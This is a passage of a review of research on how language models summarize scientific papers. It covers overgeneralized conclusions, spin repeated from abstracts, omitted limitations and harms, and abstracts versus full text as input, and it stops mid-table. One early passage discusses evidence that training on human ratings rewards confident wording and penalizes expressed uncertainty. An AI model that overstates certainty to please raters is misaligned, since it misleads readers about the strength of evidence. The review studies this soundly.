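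Models may change the certainty of claims simply because they use the wording they have seen most often in each kind of text. Belem and colleagues found some evidence consistent with this. In their newspaper task, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model adopted phrases typical of science news, such as "Scientists have", and stronger verbs, such as "discovered". The models changed certainty less often in sentences from radiology reports, a genre with firm conventions for expressing doubt. Belem and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between whether a model rated a claim as true and whether it strengthened that claim.

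Another suggested cause is training on human ratings. Developers commonly have people compare a model's responses, then train the model to produce more like the ones they preferred. If raters like confident, widely applicable answers, the model will learn to give them. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models used confident wording more often when answering questions after this kind of training, and that raters penalized expressions of uncertainty. This is decent evidence that the training makes models sound more certain, but neither study tested whether it causes them to overstate results in summaries.

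Human ratings can't fully explain overgeneralization. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 were also trained on human feedback, and they were among the models that generalized least. Participants in the 2026 study liked bare generics least, the opposite of what we would expect if ratings encouraged overgeneralization, though people may judge less carefully when comparing two complete chatbot answers than when considering one sentence.

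Peters and Chin-Yee see ChatGPT-4.5 as support for the idea that training on ratings makes models generalize more, because it was still a "research preview" and generalized less than most of the other new models. But that is one model, and we can't tell from that label how much training on ratings it had received. A better test would have the same model summarize the same abstracts before and after that training.

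They also mention catastrophic forgetting, in which new training disrupts a skill the model already had. This could explain why some newer models did worse, but it doesn't explain why most of the errors broadened the conclusions. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 conclusions and narrowed only 2.

### Spin that models repeat

A summary can stay close to an abstract and still overstate the result, because the abstract may contain spin, favorable wording that the data don't support. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an estimate that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when a trial's main result isn't statistically significant. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model classified 44.6% of 663 psychiatric abstracts as having possible or probable spin. A summary that repeats spin would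 pass Peters and Chin-Yee's test, since it is no broader than its source.

Yun and colleagues used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that were written to sound positive although the main result was not significant. Other researchers had rewritten each abstract neutrally for an earlier experiment. In one pair, the original concluded that a breast cancer treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the neutral version concluded that it was "not more effective". Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients.

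On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin than after the neutral one, compared with a difference of 0.71 for the clinicians and researchers in the earlier experiment. The difference was larger for all 22 models than for the experts, which fits a wider lack of skepticism toward weak studies. This was true even of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time when asked. Some of the neutral versions also reported disappointing outcomes that the originals left out, so the pairs differed in evidence as well as tone, but the experts had read the same pairs.

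The models then wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, and three of the models rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Treatments scored 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the summarized abstract had spin, depending on which model did the rating. These gaps are close to those for the abstracts themselves, which suggests that most of the spin carried over into the summaries. But no people rated the summaries, and models that are easily swayed by spin may exaggerate its effect. Yun and colleagues couldn't tell whether the summaries added new spin.

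They repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The gaps between summaries shrank to 0.80 to 1.70 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Yun and colleagues reduced the average gap for the cancer trials from 3.38 to 1.14 points by prompting models to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. This helped less with the other 150 abstracts, and they tested it only on ratings, not on summaries.

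Abstracts may also be changing as researchers use LLMs to write them. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine learning papers, shows that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in abstracts after LLMs came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about as common. The timing doesn't prove that LLMs caused the drop. But if hedging keeps declining, future tests that use abstracts as the baseline could find less exaggeration in summaries because the abstracts contain fewer hedges for the summaries to omit.

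## Limitations, methods and null results left out

Omissions are harder to count than invented claims because every summary leaves out most of the paper, so someone first has to decide what the summary should have included.

Experts often disagree about what a summary should include. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked specialists how important it was for a summary to answer questions such as "What significant statistical results are reported?" Three doctors rating questions about clinical trials agreed moderately (an average correlation of 0.46). Five astrophysicists rating questions about the discussion sections of papers in their field barely agreed (0.16).

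Another approach is to learn from what people include in their own summaries. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) do this for patient records in *OmitEHR*. They describe omission as the most common failure of LLM summaries of these records. Their program learns which sentences clinicians included in summaries written before LLMs were widely used, then flags important sentences that an LLM's summary doesn't cover. This would probably work badly for papers. Authors rarely mention limitations in their abstracts, so a program trained on abstracts would learn to treat limitations as unimportant.

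A fixed list of items to check avoids that problem, at least for studies that test a treatment. In *FactPICO* (2024), raters score how accurately a trial summary describes the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, each from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomized trials, has a longer list for abstracts that includes blinding and harms. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, an abstract should accurately record how the trial was done and what it found, partly because some readers can't get the full report, and the same argument applies to AI summaries.

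A usable short list has seven items: population, comparison, sample size, effect size with its uncertainty, null results, harms, and the authors' stated limitations. Qualitative and theoretical papers need a different list.

### What each item changes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics. The GPT-4o assistant read what clinicians typed into a patient's record and suggested diagnoses and treatments. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

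| Item | What the paper reports | What a reader might conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics | The result applies to doctors in hospitals |
| Comparison | Clinical officers using the same record system without the assistant | The 2.2% failure rate is the AI's own error rate |
| Sample size | 9,347 patients analyzed, 196 with treatment failure | The trial may have been too small to find anything |
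| Effect size and uncertainty | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) | The assistant has no effect |
| Null results | No significant difference in treatment failure | Patients did better, since their clinicians' treatment plans did |
| Harms | 33 serious adverse events, none of which reviewers attributed to the assistant | Nobody looked for harms |
| Limitations | One private urban network, short follow-up, too few patients to detect rare harms | The assistant is safe, and rural public clinics would get the same result |

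A summary can include a relevant detail and still be misunderstood. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and only 196 of its more than 9,000 patients had a treatment failure, so the number of patients alone could make the result seem more conclusive than it is. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant (2.2% versus 2.0%), but the estimate favored the assistant after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. A summary with only the raw percentages would make the assistant look slightly harmful. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is still possible.

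Suppose a model writes, "Clinical officers who used an AI assistant wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, and reviewers found no safety problems linked to it." The paper supports each of these claims, but the summary leaves out the main result, so most readers would conclude that patients benefited.

### Items missing from the supplied text

A model can't report a limitation that isn't in the text it was given. The abstract of the Kenyan trial describes the assistant as safe and doesn't discuss the trial's weaknesses. Agweyu and colleagues caution only in the discussion that finding no difference in harms is not evidence that the assistant is as safe as usual care. If a summary based on the abstract omits this caution, the model hasn't made an error, but readers still aren't warned.

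Most abstracts also leave out limitations. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, a 2013 survey of 300 biomedical papers, found limitations acknowledged in the discussion sections of 73% but in the abstracts of only 5.3%. In 84% of the papers with acknowledged limitations, the conclusions were not toned down to reflect them. A model given only the abstract and conclusions would therefore miss most of the limitations. Practice may have changed since 2013.

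Abstracts also often leave out harms. A small model that searched the 200 trial abstracts from early 2024 used by Trienes and colleagues found information on adverse effects in only about 26% of them. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* judged only 10 of 58 abstracts adequate, though an abstract could also fail for poor reporting of the design or the benefits.

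Abstracts also often leave out details of methods. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (2026) cites a review of 356 abstracts of surgical trials. On average, the abstracts met 6.1 of 15 CONSORT items before the guideline and 8.1 after it. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* found no improvement in reporting between 2015 and 2023.

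Abstracts of systematic reviews should be more likely to mention limitations, because their reporting guideline, PRISMA, calls for them. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* lists five kinds: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecision, indirect evidence (such as a short-term outcome) and likely publication bias.

Authors can leave out null results too. One cancer abstract in Yun and colleagues' study of spin reports that responses to a breast cancer drug lasted significantly longer than responses to the comparison drug. It omits time to treatment failure, which did not differ significantly between the groups. The neutral rewrite includes both results. A model given only the published abstract would have no information about the second result.

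### Items the model received but dropped

A length limit is the clearest cause of these omissions. Trienes and colleagues had 13 models summarize the trial abstracts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checked which questions could be answered from each summary. Even the 10-word summaries usually included the topic of the study and the condition treated. The study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

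The models also gave statistical results less weight than the doctors did. All three doctors rated these results 5 out of 5, but the models included them only often enough to earn the equivalent of 2.5. The summaries did include adverse effects fairly consistently when an abstract mentioned them. Longer summaries retained more, but even at 200 words GPT-4o's summaries contained only 81% of the information the questions covered, although the abstracts averaged just 290 words. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier.

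Position in the paper is a weaker explanation for these omissions. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that all the models tested underused evidence from the middle of long inputs, and that ordinary extra training didn't fix this. But *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) found no consistent link in scientific papers between the position of key arguments and how many of them the summary covered, although summaries of legal opinions covered less when the key arguments came later. Newer models may have little trouble with position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune to position bias, but it tested multiple-choice and multi-document tasks, not summaries of papers. Where the bias remains, methods and secondary results are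 probably at greater risk than limitations, which usually come near the end.

The request can also cause omissions. A user who asks for the main takeaway is asking the model to leave out nearly everything else, which usually includes null secondary outcomes and weaknesses in the design. None of the studies described here isolates the effect of asking for the main takeaway, but Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, show how much a prompt can matter. They run a newsletter for doctors that summarizes trials from their abstracts. They compared the instruction "Summarize this abstract" with a prompt that named the items to include, and a reviewer checked summaries of 96 abstracts. The table shows how often each item was both present and correct.

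| Item | Bare prompt | Prompt naming the items |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Trial phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |

The reviewer checked the summaries against the abstracts, so the gap between the prompts can't be due to details missing from the abstracts. The bare prompt did well on population and outcome, which almost any account of a trial includes, but badly on the details readers need to judge the trial. The figures combine omissions with errors, only one person checked the summaries, and the tests used older OpenAI models, mostly GPT-3.5. The reviewer also didn't score effect sizes, harms or limitations.

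In a later check of 30 summaries from September and October 2025, Zorcic and colleagues found invented or incorrect content in 0% to 6.7% of summaries, depending on the item. They marked an item "not applicable" if it was in the abstract but not in the summary. A summary that left out every item could therefore get a perfect score, so the low rates don't measure omissions.

A model given a paper's full text may still omit necessary items. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* describes an earlier study in which GPT wrote new abstracts from full trial reports. Raters found the new abstracts more readable than the originals, but the new versions met substantially fewer items on the CONSORT reporting checklist.

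### How people and models compare

*Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, *JMIR Formative Research*, February 2026) provides some of the best evidence that models don't simply omit more than people. The study compared human and ChatGPT entries for an annotated bibliography, which are short summaries that also assess each source and relate it to other work. A public health professor and a recent master's graduate each wrote entries for 15 highly cited biomedical papers, 30 in total. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023 and GPT-5 in September 2025 produced another 45 for the same papers. The models received the text of the papers, not just the abstracts.

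Two epidemiologists rated the entries without being told who wrote them. They scored coverage of the main points from 1 to 7, looked for errors, and noted whether each entry discussed both the quality of the paper and its context in the literature.

| Share of entries | ChatGPT, assessor 1 | People, assessor 1 | ChatGPT, assessor 2 | People, assessor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main points scored 6 or 7 | 67% | 60% | 42% | 47% |
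| No errors | 64% | 83% | 36% | 73% |
| Multiple errors | 18% | 3% | 44% | 7% |
| Quality and context both present | 73% | 27% | 80% | 10% |

ChatGPT covered the main points about as well as the people did and discussed quality and context far more often, which suggests that omission is not just a weakness of models. ChatGPT also made more errors, although for assessor 1 the difference was not quite statistically significant.

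An entry got credit for discussing quality and context even if what it said was wrong. In 6 of its 15 entries, GPT-5 warned of "selection bias" in reviews that had not searched the literature systematically, when the correct term was publication bias. In another entry, it made a much worse mistake and described a paper on human papillomavirus instead of the assigned one on jaw disorders. Credit for discussing quality and context also doesn't show that a model reported the limitations stated in the paper, since it can add a standard caveat without finding it there.

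The human entries averaged 90 words, compared with 113 for the AI entries, so they had less room for an assessment. Hiding the source from the assessors didn't work well, because assessor 2 correctly guessed who had written 71 of the 75 entries and assessor 1 had produced the GPT-5 entries himself. The published figures for errors and coverage combine the three versions of ChatGPT, so they don't show how much GPT-5 improved on the 2023 models.

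A trial by Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, measured more directly whether summaries describe limitations, and people did worse there too. ChatGPT-4o summarized 18 recent reviews from their abstracts. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed these summaries and the published human ones without knowing which were which. They judged that the summary sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence in 64% of assessments of ChatGPT's summaries and 36% of assessments of the human ones. For the results, the figures were 94% and 61%.

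Limitations were missing or inadequate in over a third of the assessments of ChatGPT's summaries and nearly two thirds of the assessments of the human-written ones. The comparison favored ChatGPT because Ágústsdóttir and colleagues based both the prompt and the checklist on Cochrane's guidance. They had also revised the prompt after early versions led ChatGPT to omit or change content. Two of the paper's authors did the assessments, and each proportion comes from only 18 summaries, assessed twice. The result shows that a model can report limitations well when the prompt asks for them and the abstract is likely to contain them. The results might be very different if the prompt only asked for a summary of a trial.

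Elaraby and Litman counted a broader kind of omission, key arguments missing from summaries of 40 computer graphics papers. Eight small open models summarized the full papers, and an LLM judge checked each summary for facts from the sentences that human annotators had rated most relevant. Depending on the model and the judge, the summaries left out 33% to 50% of these facts and misstated 0.2% to 1.3%. The judge looked only for these facts, so the second range doesn't measure how often the summaries invented claims.

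The study also scored human summaries by the average share of each key argument they covered. With GPT-4o as the judge, the human summaries scored 0.84 and the best model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.80. With a different judge, both scored about 0.81. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might well cover more.

Comparable rates for harms and null results don't seem to exist. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, reviewers often complained that AI-written overviews lacked safety information, but their comments can't be turned into a rate, and the overviews covered whole treatments rather than single papers. For null results, the closest evidence is still from Yun and colleagues, who used other models to rate how favorable summaries of unsuccessful cancer trials were. They didn't count how many of those summaries mentioned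 that the main result was not significant.

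## Tests that compare abstracts with full text as the source

A model can report a paper's limitations or null results only if they appear in its input, so full text should allow better summaries than abstracts. Researchers who compared the two got conflicting results, partly because they measured different outcomes.

Suppose a model summarizes the made-up nurse study twice, first from an abstract that doesn't mention the dropouts and then from the full text. The first summary states that nurses on melatonin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner. The second adds that a third of the nurses dropped out, and that nurses under 40 fell asleep 15 minutes sooner, though the paper's figure for them is 20. The first is more faithful because it contains no errors, while the second has better coverage because it includes the dropouts. Their answer accuracy is equal if a test asks only whether melatonin helped,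 since both lead to the same answer. Readers could prefer either summary, since someone who hasn't read the paper wouldn't notice the wrong number or the missing dropouts.

### Questions about medical treatments

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of 24 models on its own benchmark, MedEvidence, which has 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question is about how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used, but not the review, and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. An answer is counted as correct if it matches the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy, at 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%.

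In the main test, models received the full text of openly available studies and the abstracts of the rest. Polzak and colleagues then repeated the test with abstracts only. The best models usually did better with full text. DeepSeek R1, for example, gained 4.8% (about 14 questions, if these are percentage points). Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts only, and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, which has extra medical training, gained 24.8%.

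HuatuoGPT's large gain may be due more to the length of the input than to its content. Polzak and colleagues limited this model to about 16,000 tokens, compared with 131,000 for DeepSeek R1. When the articles exceeded a model's limit, the model read them in chunks and revised its answer after each one, a method similar to the running summaries that did worse in Wan and colleagues' tests. HuatuoGPT also gave no valid answer to more than 40% of the questions in the main test, and these counted as wrong. Using abstracts would have avoided most of the chunking and perhaps some of the invalid answers. Across the benchmark, accuracy fell on the longest inputs except among models with more than 100 billion parameters, which suggests that long inputs are mainly a problem for smaller models.

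DeepSeek R1's gain probably understates the value of full text. Only 114 of the 329 studies had full text available, so in the full-text condition the models still had only the abstract for about two thirds of the studies.

The choice of questions also favored abstracts. Annotators kept a question only if the supplied texts gave usable figures for studies that carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis. They dropped questions most often because the abstracts left out the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. If the nurse study had reported next-day sleepiness only in a table, and the paper were behind a paywall, MedEvidence would not have included a question about sleepiness, even though a model with the full text would have the advantage there.

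The filter suits Polzak and colleagues' main purpose, which was to test how well models reason from adequate evidence. But the benchmark therefore can't be used to measure how often an abstract lacks the answer. The annotators marked which of the remaining questions needed the full text, and a comparison limited to those questions would be more informative than the average over all 284.

### Full text without skepticism

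Models can accept a weak result even when they have all the relevant text. One MedEvidence question is whether daily testing of school contacts, instead of 10 days of isolation, changes the rate of coronavirus infection. The one relevant study was openly available, so the models had its full text in the main test. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. None of the 24 models got this question right. DeepSeek V3, for example, answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question covered all infections.

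Models were wrong most often when the correct answer was "uncertain effect." Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike human experts, lack skepticism toward low-quality findings. As evidence, they report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% when none did.

That comparison is partly circular because Polzak and colleagues decided whether a study agreed with the review by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. For a question with just one study, this is nearly the same as the test itself. The models also did better when the Cochrane reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, which is a more independent result. This pattern remained when Polzak and colleagues used a longer prompt to have the models grade each study's design, and that prompt lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly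 20%.

All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may produce more critical summaries. Still, the school example shows why providing the full text may not be enough. A summary can include the missing test results only if the model identifies them as weakening the finding.

### Lay summaries by very small models

Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Abstracts or full text?*, compared abstracts with full text as sources for writing summaries. They used biomedical papers from PLOS and eLife that come with lay summaries, which explain the research to non-specialists. Authors write these for PLOS, and editors write them for eLife. The test sets contained 1,305 PLOS papers and 227 eLife papers. The PLOS articles averaged 8,902 tokens and their abstracts 349, while the eLife articles averaged 14,046 and their abstracts 217.

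Evgin and colleagues had two models with about a billion parameters each, Qwen3.5-0.8B and MobileLLM-Pro, write lay summaries from either the abstract or the full article. Some prompts contained only an instruction, and others also included one or three examples. The researchers also fine-tuned the models by training them further on papers paired with their lay summaries.

Using abstracts instead of full text as the source gave a higher overall score in all 16 comparisons and made the process about five times faster. But the overall score averages 11 metrics, and only three of them measure faithfulness, so a summary can score higher overall while being less faithful. Of the other metrics, four measure similarity to the published lay summary and four measure readability.

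The averaging also exaggerates some small differences. Evgin and colleagues rescaled each metric so that the worst setting in a comparison got 0 and the best got 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

Scores on the readability metrics, where lower is better, were subtracted from 1 after rescaling. In the prompting runs on PLOS papers, BERTScore, which measures similarity, varied only from 0.822 to 0.847. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen's summaries of abstracts scored 0.020 higher than its summaries of full text, a difference that became 0.80 after rescaling. On SummaC, a faithfulness metric, the full-text summaries led by 0.41, which became 0.90. Rescaling therefore made the small difference in similarity nearly cancel out the large difference in faithfulness.

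The three faithfulness metrics also disagree with one another. These are the scores for prompts without examples:

| Model and papers | SummaC: abstract | SummaC: full text | FENICE: abstract | FENICE: full text | LongDocFACTScore: abstract | LongDocFACTScore: full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PLOS | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, eLife | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
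| MobileLLM, PLOS | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MobileLLM, eLife | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

For Qwen on PLOS papers, full text did better than abstracts on two of the three metrics. The average of the three rescaled metrics was 0.68 for full text and 0.44 for abstracts, but abstracts had the higher overall score, 0.71 to 0.64. Abstracts did better on LongDocFACTScore in all 16 comparisons. On SummaC, full text did better in all eight comparisons with Qwen, while abstracts did better in seven of the eight with MobileLLM.

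Evgin and colleagues measured the summaries' consistency with "the source text" but don't specify whether that means the article, the abstract, or whichever of the two the model received. If they checked each summary against its own input, the metrics had about 25 times as much text in which to find support for a summary of a full PLOS article as for a summary of an abstract. SummaC and FENICE look for the best match, so the extra text could raise their scores. That fits Qwen's results on PLOS but not MobileLLM's. If they checked every summary against the abstract, a summary from full text would lose points for correct details that appear only in the body. The comparison would be fair to both inputs only if they checked every summary against the full article.

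A high SummaC score can also come from copying. Qwen scored 0.99 after fine-tuning on full eLife articles, and its summaries were the hardest to read of the four fine-tuned settings on all four readability metrics. Copying technical sentences from the article would explain both results, though this is only a guess.

At least one of the full-text results looks like a training failure. Without fine-tuning or examples, MobileLLM's summaries of full PLOS articles scored 0.21 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the published lay summary. The score fell to 0.09 after fine-tuning on full articles, while fine-tuning on abstracts gave 0.41. Evgin and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might have gone better. The summaries that scored 0.09 on ROUGE still scored a respectable 0.81 on FENICE, which is another reason not to rely on a single metric.

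The study's main limitation is the small size of its models, and Evgin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to larger ones. They cite an earlier test on eLife papers by Basu and colleagues, in which a model with 8 billion parameters did better on several metrics after fine-tuning on full text. They also cite the LaySummX team, which found that abstracts gave better factuality scores on both PLOS and eLife papers. Abstracts may be the better source for models this small, but there is little reason to assume the same of the much larger models behind most commercial services.

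Shaik's (2025) master's thesis, *When It Comes to Scientific Information Extraction and LLMs, Less Is More*, suggests that small models may need a shorter input but not necessarily an abstract. Shaik asked three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to find the melting points of polymers in 50 papers. No model extracted any from the full articles. Shaik also used a program to select short passages that mentioned a polymer, a melting point and a number, which made up about 2% of the text. From these passages, the models extracted up to 49 pairs of polymer and melting point.

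### Gene descriptions by stronger models

*Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026) comes closest to a comparison that uses strong 2026 models. Its system describes what each human protein-coding gene does, using the abstracts of papers about that gene, so each description covers many papers rather than one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the abstracts and lists the findings that rest on direct experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes a description from the list, without seeing the abstracts.

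Di Bernardo and Cheeseman reran the reading step with full papers instead of abstracts on a test set of 100 genes, about half of them chosen because they were difficult. For the 76 genes where both versions produced a substantive description, Sonnet extracted 1,075 findings from full text and 925 from abstracts, an increase of 16.2%, or about two per gene. The reading step used about 15 times as many tokens with full text. The writing step normally costs 2.4 times as much as reading the abstracts, so if that cost stayed the same, the whole process would be about five times as expensive.

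An LLM judge then compared the descriptions. The full-text version won 20 times, lost 24 and tied 33. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman conclude that abstracts are the right default for describing genes on this scale. That seems reasonable for a short account of a gene's main function, but the result is weaker evidence that abstracts contain nearly everything a reader needs.

Full text could be retrieved for only about 46% of the cited papers. If findings were spread evenly across papers, a 16% increase overall would mean about 35% more findings from the papers read in full. The count also doesn't measure coverage, because there was no complete list of findings to compare it with, and it doesn't show whether the 150 extra findings were important or even correct.

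The extra findings may also have had little chance to affect the judge's verdict. The system keeps descriptions to roughly the length of entries in UniProt, a reference database of proteins, so Opus may have left many of the findings out. In the study's comparisons with UniProt, the judge chose the description that the retrieved papers supported better. If it had only the abstracts when it compared descriptions based on abstracts with those based on full text, it might have found no support for a correct detail from the full text. The judge was also Prometheus-8x7b, a much weaker model than the two that produced the descriptions, rather than biologists who might use them.

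### A very low error rate

Strong models can be faithful to abstracts, as Affinage's error rate shows. The judge checked 388 claims about the test genes against the abstracts and flagged about 4%. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman then reviewed the flagged claims by hand and found only one real error, or 0.26% of the total. Across the whole genome, the judge flagged about 2% of 97,111 claims and marked 28 as contradicting the source, but nobody reviewed the genome-wide claims by hand.

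These figures are far better than most error rates for summaries of papers, but they measure faithfulness to abstracts, so a description that repeats an abstract's overstatement would pass. The 0.26% also excludes any errors the judge didn't flag. Under the prompt, Opus must write without hedges and list uncertainties separately as open questions. Someone who reads only the description may therefore be more certain than the papers justify, even if every claim counts as supported.

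Di Bernardo and Cheeseman also tested whether the system was relying on what the models had learned in training. When they supplied no papers, it declined to write a description in all 18 cases. In another 18 cases, they supplied the name of one gene with abstracts about a different one. The system declined eight times, and the other ten times it wrote a description based on the supplied abstracts. It never cited a paper outside them.

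The test with no papers is good evidence that the system doesn't fill gaps from memory, at least when it has no papers to draw on. The test with mismatched papers is less convincing. The system has Opus cite each finding by its number in the list, so Opus would rarely cite an outside paper even if it used outside knowledge. And in those ten cases, someone who asked about the first gene would have received information about the second. A service that attached the wrong PDF to a paper could similarly produce a summary that is faithful to the PDF but useless to the reader.

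Models have quickly become better at declining to answer when their sources lack the information. For 20 of the test genes, the retrieved papers didn't establish how the gene works, so the right response was to write nothing. Opus 4.5 wrote a description for 19 of them, while Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 each did so for one. An abstract may likewise lack the answer to a user's question, so older tests may overstate how often current models invent details when they have only the abstract.

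### Reading more to find papers

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that access to more of each paper made little difference to AI agents' results, but it tested them on finding papers rather than summarizing them. Lead authors from 207 computer science projects identified earlier papers that had inspired their work or could have done so. The agents received each project's research question and had to find those papers in a collection of about 191,000.

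The agents normally saw only titles and abstracts. For 100 of the questions, Kim and colleagues let an agent built on GPT-4.1 read beyond the abstracts of the papers it found. They tried adding the introduction, the methods, the bibliography, or both the introduction and the bibliography. They also tried returning the full paper and letting the agent request one section at a time. None of these six policies changed the share of the right papers in the agent's top 20 by more than 0.04.

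Kim and colleagues think the main obstacle was finding the right papers rather than understanding them. In their main test, about half of the right papers never appeared in any of the agents' searches, so the agents couldn't read them. The agents' reading was also limited. Each reading stopped at 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of a typical paper, so even the "full paper" policy usually left out the end. Reading and searching also shared a limit of five rounds. The result gives little reason to expect the same for summaries, because there the model already has the right paper.

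### Scoring the quality of research

Several researchers have compared abstracts with full text by asking models to score a paper's quality and checking the scores against experts'. According to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), ChatGPT's scores agree better with experts' when it has only the title and abstract than when it has the full text. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes the same pattern, including for case studies of the effects of research outside universities. But *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) suggests that the choice of input may make only a minor difference.

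*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) used a model to compare papers with one another and identify borderline cases that needed extra reviewers. On 100 papers, the model consistently agreed more with human reviewers when given the full PDF than when given the abstract, by about 0.04 to 0.10. The gap was largest (about 0.40 against 0.30) when only a small share of papers could get extra reviews.

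Full text could make quality scores worse. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) suggests that the extra detail might distract models when they assign a score, although it helps them give more detailed feedback. According to the study of departmental scores, a model might also mistake a literature review's criticisms of earlier work for criticisms of the paper itself. A model could make the same mistake in a summary, for example by listing another study's weakness among the paper's limitations.

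In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B rate 73,489 articles from 15 MDPI journals in the health and life sciences on a scale from 1 to 4. Each model scored every article five times from the abstract and five times from the full text. The average score rose from 2.46 with abstracts to 2.61 with full text for GPT-OSS, and from 2.69 to 2.94 for Gemma.

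The input also changed which topics scored relatively high. GPT-OSS gave relatively higher scores to machine learning papers when it read abstracts and to food quality papers when it read full text. Gemma gave relatively higher scores to randomized trials from abstracts and to soil research from full text. Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles, so the results show that the input changes a model's judgment, but they don't show which input makes it more accurate.

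Thelwall suggests that models may be unable to evaluate complex methods and may treat a long, detailed methods section as a sign of quality. This fits the lack of skepticism that Polzak and colleagues found. If he is right, full text could give a model the study's limitations but also lead it to judge the study more favorably. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects the wording of summaries.

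Even if abstracts were as good as full text for scoring papers, they could still be a poor source for summaries. A clear question and a strong main result may be enough to predict an expert's score for the nurse study, but a reader couldn't learn from them that a third of the nurses dropped out.

### Details that abstracts rarely contain

How well an abstract works as a source depends on what the reader wants to know. In *EpiLens* (2026), a model labeled 214 epidemiology papers from their titles and abstracts, scoring 0.81 for geography but only 0.21 for whether the data were accessible. Using text from the body of the paper helped most with data access, but giving the model the whole body was not clearly better than giving it 15 selected passages.

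An abstract may also not be enough for assessing a paper's methods. In *Large Language Models for Full-Text Methods Assessment*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied how well models assess methods in 180 papers on mediation analysis, which examines how much of a treatment's effect works through an intermediate step. In the nurse study, for example, researchers might ask whether melatonin helps by lowering body temperature. To judge the answer, a reader has to know what the researchers measured, when they measured it and which other influences they adjusted for. A 250-word abstract seldom has room for these details. The study is about full-text assessment, so it can't show how much accuracy a model would lose with the abstract alone, but the loss is likely to be greatest for this kind of detail.

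### The comparison that is still missing

The main tests differ both in what they measured and in what they used as the standard:

| Test | Outcome | Standard | Which input did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polzak and colleagues | Answer accuracy | Conclusions of Cochrane reviews | Usually full text for the best models, abstracts for most of the weakest |
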